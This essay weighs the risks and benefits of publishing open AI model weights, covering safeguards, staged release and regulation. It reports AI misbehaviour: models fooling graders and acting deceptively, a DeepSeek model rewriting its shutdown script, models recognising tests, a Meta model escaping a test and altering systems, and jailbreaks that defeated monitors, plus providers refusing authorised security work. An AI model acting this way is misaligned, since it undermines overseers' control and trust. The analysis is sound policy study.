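| Rapid fixes, and rewards for people who report weaknesses | OpenAI could publish a fix but could not make anyone install it |
| Security against theft of the weights | It would have nothing left to protect |

OpenAI's tests suggest that the safeguards outside the model mattered. On difficult prompts written by biology PhDs, the model gave an acceptable answer 92% of the time with its training as the only safeguard. In another exercise, 19 testers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of these produced information of practical use for developing weapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

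OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, inside information about its safeguards, and the institute found a jailbreak that defeated every layer of them. OpenAI was patching it, and said that anyone developing it on the live service would have triggered enough alerts to be banned.

The company ran most of these tests on its own product, so the results may be too favorable. The monitor also makes mistakes that affect honest users. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

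OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give the company time to notice. Someone with the weights could ask the same questions on a private machine for years without anyone noticing. Some open models lack working refusals from the start. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

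### A release that nobody can reverse

In spring 2025 OpenAI discovered that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and it restored the previous version for everyone. If OpenAI had published the updated weights, it could only have asked people to stop using them.

OpenAI faced this problem later that year with gpt-oss. On 11 July, with the release planned for the following week, Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, called the model "phenomenal" but added, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI can deprecate, or retire, any model it hosts.

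Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. The delay was about three weeks, a short wait for more testing of something the company could never withdraw. But OpenAI treated permanence as a reason to test for longer, and then published. The model was also weaker than OpenAI's best, and the company kept the model's base version private, so the episode provides little evidence on whether permanence should stop a developer from publishing a frontier base model.

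Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which makes it harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, noted that this can deter many casual wrongdoers, though not determined ones.

Supporters of open weights value permanence partly because it stops governments and providers from taking a model away, but that protection can't be limited to honest users. A dangerous model may become less of a threat over time if defences improve or newer models make it obsolete, so a mistaken release does the most harm where defences take years to build.

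### Abilities that appear after release

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but cannot test the versions other people will later make from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how people fine-tune a published model, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools so that it can act by itself, and then upload the results for others to modify again. Nobody has to test these versions before using them. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to the modified versions.

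Their evidence is mostly about people removing refusals. For a base model, the larger worry is that further training will make it more capable. DeepSeek's August 2026 version of V4-Pro scored far higher on software engineering than the April version, possibly through post-training alone. Outsiders can do similar work. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This was ordinary commercial development, and Uren gives no figure for how much the model improved, but a company with less benign aims could build on public weights in the same way.

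Safety testers can allow for some improvement in a model after they test it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, examined GPT-5's reasoning model before its release and tentatively concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", meaning copying itself and continuing to run outside anyone's control. METR expected this to remain true through further development up to about as large a step as the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. A developer that hosts a model can repeat the tests before each upgrade, but people who improve a published base model may exceed that margin without checking.

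A developer could reduce this uncertainty by giving its base model the best post-training it can and testing the result before deciding whether to publish the base. That would give a reasonable estimate of what skilled outsiders could do with the model over the next few months. It would be much less useful for predicting the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet. We don't yet know how far new methods can improve an old base model. If improvement soon levels off, a large safety margin at release would be enough.

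Tests can also miss abilities that are already there. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly identified the exact test. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* says that if a published model later turns out to be unacceptable, the rest of society has to respond, because nobody can reverse the release.

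### Accidents with no attacker

A separate argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. This can happen even if nobody involved is malicious. Anyone with enough money and skill could turn a raw base model into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and make no effort to ensure that it behaves safely.

Training by reward can produce bad behaviour by accident. A model that is rewarded whenever an automatic checker accepts its code may learn to fool the checker instead of writing good code. OpenAI wrote that models can learn in this way to be overconfident, to cheat and to trick fallible graders. To counter this, the company gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as coding jobs with a vital part missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks of this kind, GPT-5's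 reasoning model was deceptive in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for o3. On questions about images that OpenAI had removed, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3.

The two models differ in other ways, so this extra training may not explain the whole improvement. But somebody had to notice the problem, design the tasks and pay for the training, and a person who wants a capable agent quickly could skip those steps.

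Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran GPT-5's reasoning model through situations designed to tempt it into deceptive or covert actions. The model took such actions in about 4% of runs, while a "helpful-only" version, made to comply with requests the public version would refuse, did so in 28%. Neither version is a base model, and these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that two systems built from the same pretraining can differ greatly in honesty, depending on their later training.

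ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It tried 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. People who run downloaded weights do so without those guardrails, though rewriting a script in a test is far from escaping human control.

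The argument about careless use applies more strongly to base models than the argument about misuse does. An attacker can try to strip the refusals out of a finished model, so publishing only the finished model may not slow a determined attacker much. A careless user has no wish to remove the good behaviour the developer trained in and will probably keep it, but a base model hasn't had that training.

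On the other hand, careless people will usually choose a finished model over a base model when both are available, because it works immediately. Those who pay to post-train a base model mostly want to sell or use the result, and an agent that lies about its work is a poor product. Commercial pressure should therefore remove the failures that customers notice, but it will do less to remove rare or well-hidden ones.

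METR's finding on rogue replication suggests that accidents with a GPT-5-level model would mostly be limited, such as invented data or deleted tests. Stronger models could do more damage, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### How far Anthropic goes

Anthropic keeps its own weights private, and it was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the July 2026 open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In Anthropic's published response, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities.

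Amodei worried most that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He thought that publishing weights was irrelevant to this danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services.

Amodei's secondary concern was cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones in these areas, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

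Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would have to be global to work. Amodei thought China might agree to them, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too.

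Amodei wrote that any extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, has since said more bluntly that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Cybernews reported. This is nearly true when comparing two copies of the same model, one with the developer's controls and one without. It doesn't follow that publication does more harm than good, or even that the extra risk is large, since a model too weak to help an attacker adds little risk in either form.

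### Where the International AI Safety Report stands

Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. On benefits, they point out that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so people in poorer regions may depend on open weights to take part in AI development. Others can adapt a published model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. More people can also look for its flaws, though they may not find them.

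Besides removing safeguards and oversight, publishing the weights may endanger closed models, because attackers may be able to study the public weights to find weaknesses in similar private systems. Companies that build products on an open model also inherit its flaws and may never install the developer's corrections.

Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the extra risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For more capable models, they want developers to run the risk tests they would apply to a closed model before release, and additional ones because bad actors can fine-tune the weights.

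They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) favor acting early. They wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is slightly too strong, because each year that many people have a model and no disaster follows is some evidence that the model is safe. The evidence is weak, because very few people attempt mass murder, and it is almost no evidence about a more capable successor.

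DeepSeek now accepts much of the argument for a higher standard of proof. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had criticised it for releasing its earlier model V3.2 without any published safety testing. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a policy that judges downloadable weights separately from its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If a model matches the world's best in a dangerous field, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if it has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

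### Closed models fail too

One objection is that withholding weights has not kept people safe. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, replied to Princen that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed. Bengio and colleagues also cite AI companies' analyses indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

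These failures show that f, the share of harm that hosting fails to prevent, is well above zero, but not that it is close to 1. When the UK testers got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI could repair them for all users at once. Toh and Jain make a similar point about closed models that customers can fine-tune. Researchers have removed refusals this way, but the provider can detect the attempt and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

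Records of misuse are also skewed toward closed models. AI companies can see the traffic to their products and report criminal use, but nobody sees the traffic of a model running on a private machine. A longer list of known abuses of closed models is therefore poor evidence that they are more dangerous than open ones.

Theft is a harder problem for the case for withholding. If someone steals private weights, the developer loses all its controls over that copy, just as it would after publication. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cited research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would have reason to keep a stolen model secret, so a theft might not make the model available to everyone. Withholding weights is thus a better defence against amateurs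 and ordinary criminals than against a powerful state, which may be able to steal a model or train its own. Amodei fears such states most, which is consistent with his giving priority to controls on chips.

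## Release under conditions: testing, delay and vetted access

Some people on each side of the argument would accept publication under certain conditions. Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models tested first, and AI Frontiers was willing to require independent testing where necessary. DeepSeek now expects itself to document evidence of safety before it publishes a model that matches the world's best in a dangerous field. They disagree about who should set the conditions and check that they are met. The conditions are also harder to apply to a base model, because most tests and rules assume a finished product.

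### Mandatory tests before release

In June 2026, Amodei proposed strict conditions for releasing models, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. Outside testers would assess every model above a certain threshold of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated AI research. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so for an open model the government could rely only on its power to block release.

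The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, shows how government testing before release could work. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway.

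The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, and the risk is tolerable for a hosted model. But if a developer published weights on day 61, a problem discovered on day 62 would be found too late to stop the release. A law that covered open weights would probably need a different default.

Testing a base model as it stands would also be misleading, because an examiner who just asks it questions may get poor answers and conclude that it is harmless. In practice the agency would have to test the best finished model built on that base, and better post-training could soon make the result out of date, as may have happened with V4-Pro between April and August 2026. Gottheimer and Lawler would require a new review after a substantial modification, but that works only if the developer makes the modification. Once the base weights are public, other people can modify the model without telling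 anyone.

Legislators also have to decide which models to test. Biometric Update described a 2025 bill that would have banned developers from deploying models above a computing threshold, expressly including open-source release, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Computing is easy to measure, but better post-training makes smaller base models more capable, so a fixed threshold would miss some capable models. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for rules based on capability instead, with independent assessment and a required evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Capability is harder to measure, and somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

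The main drawback is delay. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that the rules he supported would exempt less capable models (Fortune, 2026). A month or two is a short wait for the few models still covered, provided the agency has enough qualified staff to keep to that schedule.

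The strongest objection is that a national law binds only the companies within its reach. Anthropic conceded that testing would have to be global to work. An American test could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing V4-Pro-Base, and delaying an American base model of the same strength now would hurt its users somewhat while protecting hardly anyone. The test would do the most good for models stronger than anything already public. But the American companies with the strongest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already keep the base versions private, so for now the law would mostly block releases they have shown little wish to make.

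### Scrutiny that depends on the frontier

Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026 for developers to adopt voluntarily. The framework would base the amount of checking on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model stronger than any closed one would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model level with the best closed models would go through standardised tests, and its developer would follow shared safety guidance. A model well below them would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry.

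Concordia AI and Z.ai combine this with limits that apply whatever the competition is doing. Each model goes into one of three zones:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model.
- Yellow: the developer restricts access or opens it in stages.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

Since anyone can modify an open model, it should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer should attack its model before publishing, for example by fine-tuning it to cause harm, and give auditors full access to the weights. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever it makes a material change to the training data, the post-training or the model's ability to use tools.

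This method suits base models better than ordinary tests do, because it measures what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights. But Concordia AI and Z.ai write that safety training is the only protection that still applies after publication. A base model hasn't had any, so a developer whose base model falls in the yellow zone would have to rely on having filtered the training text, or keep the model on its own servers.

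This scheme leaves the decision to the developer, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in lenient rules for models like its own. The burden falls mainly on the few developers near the frontier, which is an advantage over a rule that applies equally to every open model.

Simplifying the evaluation of models well below the frontier has a weakness, because the frontier moves. In August 2025 GPT-5 was at the frontier, and OpenAI considered its abilities in biology serious enough to add safeguards. A base model of that class is now well below the frontier and would qualify for a simplified evaluation, although viruses are still as dangerous. The fixed limits are meant to catch such a model, but they work only if the simplified evaluation can detect that the model exceeds them.

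Concordia AI and Z.ai don't define "well below" in months or test scores. DeepSeek estimated a smaller gap between V4-Pro and the best closed models than CAISI did. Companies usually exaggerate how good their models are, but under this scheme a company that wanted to avoid an audit would have a reason to understate it.

### Opening access in stages

Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its API and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

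Thinking Machines, an AI company that recently published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, describes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Defenders would get early access to a strong model so that they could find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights, and the company might stop at any stage.

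For a base model, the most useful intermediate stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers bring their own data and training methods but never receive the weights. This gives businesses much of what they want from a base model while the developer keeps control of it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells such a service, Tinker, but it acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompt access alone.

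Whether a delay reduces harm or only postpones it depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, and that publishing it after t months would then do harm D(t). If each month of waiting loses benefits worth b, the wait is worthwhile when

p[D(0) − D(t)] > bt.

If nobody builds defences during the delay, D(t) equals D(0), the left side is zero, and waiting achieves nothing. (The formula leaves out a separate benefit: tests during the delay might reveal a danger and stop the release.) In cybersecurity, a few months can be valuable. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, so they could prepare. In biology, a few months would help very little if Amodei is right that defending a population takes years.

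Staged release also needs rules for moving between stages. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify a step, what should halt the release or how to measure whether society is ready. Until a developer commits to answers, it can speed up or stop for commercial reasons and call the decision a safety judgement. Delaying a release loses most of its value if a competitor publishes an equally strong model in the meantime.

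### A timetable in return for legal protection

Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed that any company claiming this protection should have to publish "capable open-weight versions" of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

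Some legislators would let companies cooperate on more than preventing theft. In June, Congressman Latta of Ohio proposed an amendment that would, on certain conditions, let companies coordinate to reduce security risks by delaying or limiting the release of AI. Competitors could use it to jointly keep strong models off the market, and an obligation to publish would give the public something in return for the exemption.

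The Manhattan Institute's main concern is competition with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies publish models irregularly, and a timetable would let developers plan around the next release.

Congress would write the terms, each company would choose whether to accept them, and independent evaluators could hold a model back. A company that accepted would give up exclusive control of a model it had spent a great deal to build. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Publishing a base model would give rivals more than distillation does, since they would have the full result of pretraining.

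A laboratory could probably meet an obligation to publish "open-weight versions" by releasing only finished models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keeping its base models private. If Congress wanted researchers and companies to have the base models, it would have to require their release explicitly.

The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would be suitable, because they must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. A company could stay within the rules by publishing models too old to add much risk or benefit. A timetable also puts pressure on the evaluators, because customers will already have made plans for any release the evaluators have to stop. A laboratory that sees little value in cooperating with its rivals can decline the bargain.

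### Vetted access to the base model

The last option is to keep the weights private and let approved people use the base model on its developer's servers. A researcher would apply with a project, and the developer would check the applicant and the purpose before giving access through a special interface that keeps records and that the developer can switch off. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published studies to learn what such an interface would need to offer. They found that researchers had dropped some projects because they could not get enough access to suitable models.

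The first five rows of this table are the five kinds of access that Bucknall and Trager distinguished. The last two rows cover practical differences between borrowing a model and owning a copy.

| What a researcher may need | Vetted access to a private base model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs, and the probability of each token | Easy to provide | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, including with the researcher's own training objective | Possible, but the developer can refuse a job | Yes, with enough hardware |
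| Observing the network's internal activity | Only if the developer builds tools for it | Yes |
| Changing the network's internals | Only if the developer builds tools for it | Yes |
| Training data, earlier checkpoints and related models | The developer could share them in confidence | Not included |
| A model that never changes | Until the developer retires it | Yes |
| Experiments that the developer cannot see | No | Yes |

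Much of the research on base models could have gone ahead with vetted access. Amram's method for detecting hidden intentions and Binz and colleagues' comparison with human behaviour both need only the probabilities that the base model assigns to given answers. A developer could also privately share the checkpoints that Huang and Cai needed, which an ordinary release of the final weights leaves out.

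Research on a network's internal workings is harder without the weights. Thinking Machines says open weights let researchers show how shallow refusal training is, for instance that people can remove refusals by changing a single direction in the network's internal activity. A developer could allow that kind of work on its own servers, but such deep access makes the weights harder to secure.

The cost of hardware is one argument for vetted access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running DeepSeek's V3, a smaller model than V4-Pro-Base, locally took eight Nvidia chips costing about $256,000, plus the servers. A small university group might get more from an account on the developer's machines than from a free download it can't run, although commercial hosts may also rent out access to a public model.

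The serious objection to vetted access is that it excludes outsiders. The developer chooses who may study its model, and it has little reason to choose its harshest critics or people outside well-known universities. It may also control what researchers can share, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 base model. An independent panel could decide on applications instead. Under the Biden administration, the NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the federal government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models. But even a fair panel wouldn't help a bank or a foreign government that wants a model nobody can take away.

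Another option is to release a smaller model instead. *Position* (2025) proposes that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models, in the hope of improving safety without sacrificing innovation. Small base models were enough for several of the studies already mentioned, but researchers cannot use them to study properties that appear only in the largest models.

### The rules in late 2026

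In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The threshold does not cover biology. The order also states that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for publishing or distributing AI models.

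An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August and exempted open-weight models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported the exemption for Chinese models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported it for American ones. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the details come from people who know its contents. They told reporters that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

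Exempting Chinese models from a voluntary American programme makes little practical difference, because the US government can download and test them after release, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. The exemption for American open-weight models is harder to defend. Under the framework as reported, publishing a model's weights would exempt it from review, even though the developer could not recall them after a mistake. Tech Policy Press pointed to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

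Congress is considering several stricter proposals. Senate negotiators want to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, according to a September report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable systems to publish safety plans and submit to independent verification. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

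Other American proposals target the users of Chinese models. One bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The administration has also considered making companies disclose that they use Chinese models, but by November it had not restricted them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires the developer of an open model with "systemic risk", the category for the most powerful general-purpose models, to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Özcan and colleagues describe the accompanying Code of Practice as a voluntary guide to meeting these requirements. Because nobody can monitor downloaded copies, the Code concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users.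 Anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes a "provider" under the rules, so a company that turned a published base model into a powerful agent could acquire legal duties of its own. This partly addresses the problem of changes after release, at least for companies that regulators can find.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology that would exempt technology already public through open-source release. If the final version keeps that exemption, the controls should not affect base weights that DeepSeek has already published. They could still affect a stronger base model that its developer has not yet released.

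## Whether withholding means distrusting users

Mandatory tests, staged releases and vetted access all let a company or a government decide who may hold a model. Some critics find this insulting because they think developers distrust the public and present that distrust as concern for safety. After Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, an X user mocked its position as "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them." The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* quoted the line as a neat summary of the company's argument.

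A developer may keep weights private because it has a low opinion of the public, or because it fears a few malicious people, worries about faults in the model, or wants to protect its income.

### Four reasons for the same decision

A developer that doubts ordinary users' judgement may expect many of them to follow bad advice or become too attached to a chatbot, even though they mean no harm. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o came close to this. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), 量子位's article about the campaign to save GPT-4o, reports that in September 2025 users who had selected GPT-4o noticed a different model answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the switch as a safety measure. OpenAI had grounds for concern, because families had begun to sue it in August, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users'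 emotions in long conversations. But it was still overriding users' choice of model.

A developer can fear malicious users and still trust nearly everyone. When Amodei worries about biological attacks, he has in mind the rare person who wants to start a pandemic, and he thought legitimate American businesses were unlikely to include such people.

Faults in a model can cause harm even if everyone involved means well. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulations in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. GPT-4's base model sometimes wrote nonsense. In one case it ordered its country to disarm and to attack another country, and gave "N/A" as its reason. In another, its reasoning was a line from the opening titles of *Star Wars*. Few people would put a text predictor in charge of an army, but this is how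 one can be expected to behave when its prompt confuses it.

Less obvious faults are more worrying, because an honest user may not notice them. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test by CrowdStrike, a security company, in which DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet, even if the topic had nothing to do with the task. A programmer could put such code into a hospital's software without meaning any harm. But such faults only partly support withholding, since public weights also make it easier for outsiders to find them.

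The simplest reason to withhold weights is commercial. When OpenAI began selling access to its models through an interface in 2020, the first of its three reasons for not publishing them was that the income would help pay for its work. It also wanted to be able to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict every use of a model, it said, an interface felt "inherently safer" than a release whose access it could not adjust later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. A company can sincerely hold both reasons, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each one matters.

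### A calculation with illustrative numbers

How much does fear of a few attackers depend on distrusting everyone else? Suppose that N people can run a model, that a share s of them want to cause mass harm and will try in a given year, and that the model raises each attacker's chance of success by u. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is

A = N × s × u.

The value of u must be measured against what the attacker could do without this model, using other models, books or the internet. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates of any real model's danger.

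| Illustrative case | People able to run the model (N) | Share who want mass harm (s) | Added chance of success (u) | Expected extra attacks per year (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone is trustworthy, and the model helps attackers | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 percentage point | 0.1 |
| Far more people are dangerous, but the model doesn't help them | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a small group has access | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 percentage point | 0.0001 |

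In the first case the developer trusts 99.999% of the people who could use its model. The remaining ten people would still carry out one extra attack every ten years on average. If each attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, the developer might reasonably keep the weights private without having a low opinion of the public, though it would have to weigh those deaths against what everyone else would lose.

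In the second case, 10,000 people want to commit mass murder, but publishing the model doesn't raise their chance of success. A developer could therefore think very badly of its users and still have no safety reason, at least of this kind, to withhold the weights. A very small increase would matter almost as little. If the model raised each attacker's chance of success by one in a million, the ten attackers in the first case would cause one extra successful attack every 100,000 years on average.

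The third case assumes people are as trustworthy as in the first, and the expected number of attacks falls a thousandfold only because fewer people have the model. Vetting would probably lower s as well, but a developer that chose a thousand people by lottery would still get most of this reduction. So a developer can refuse someone access without suspecting that person of anything.

For a base model, N should include everyone who could run a finished version made by someone else. Few people can turn a base model into a capable assistant, but one skilled person can do the work and share the result.

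A capable model may also change how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine hacking scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time. All four contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. These estimates are tentative and cover only hacking, but they suggest that the simple formula can understate the danger if a model attracts new attackers or lets existing ones try more often.

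*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a similar subtraction to judge whether an AI assistant is safe enough to deploy. The developer first estimates the risk from novices without the assistant, based on how much time an attack would take them and how willing they are to spend it. It then estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards, and takes the difference. Both methods require evidence of how much risk a model adds, and general suspicion of people isn't evidence of that.

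If a is the chance that a well-meaning user causes a serious accident with the model in a year, the expected number of accidents per year is N(1 − s)a. With a million users and an illustrative chance of one in a million, this comes to about one accident a year. Because s is tiny, this number would be almost the same if no user wanted to do harm. A developer could therefore trust everyone's intentions and still withhold a model because of its faults, though the developer would need some evidence that a is large enough to matter.

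### Paternalism and harm to other people

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and competent adults can reasonably object to it. Many AI risks, such as wasted money or a foolish attachment, fall mainly on the user.

The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that a biological attack would mostly harm people who never used the model. They did not accept the risk and cannot avoid it by being careful, so a restriction meant to protect them isn't paternalistic, even if it's unwise.

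This reply does not justify every restriction. Cars and kitchen knives also hurt third parties, and governments let people buy them and punish those who misuse them. That approach works because the damage from each offence is limited and the police can often find the culprit. It would work badly for a pandemic, because punishment would come too late, if it came at all. So the reply is strong for models that could help cause mass death, and much weaker for models that could only help someone write spam or a nasty letter.

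Withholding can also harm third parties. If a research group takes a year longer to develop a treatment because it can't get a model, patients wait longer for it. Hugging Face's users could have been harmed if its investigators had not had an open model when closed ones refused to help. A developer that cites harm to others as its reason for withholding has to count these harms too.

Some restrictions on hosted models do treat legitimate users as suspects. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm whose staff use both closed and open models, reports that providers regularly refuse authorised security work, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. The firm thinks the guardrails suit the typical consumer but fit regulated professions badly. It would prefer different levels of access, with real accountability for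 those who get more, and does not conclude that everyone should have unrestricted models.

Secrecy makes such treatment worse. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic had covertly limited what Fable 5 would do for AI researchers and, after the researchers found out, kept the limits but made them visible. Researchers who don't know about a limit can't complain about it, ask for an exception or switch models to avoid it, and they may blame the quality of their own work.

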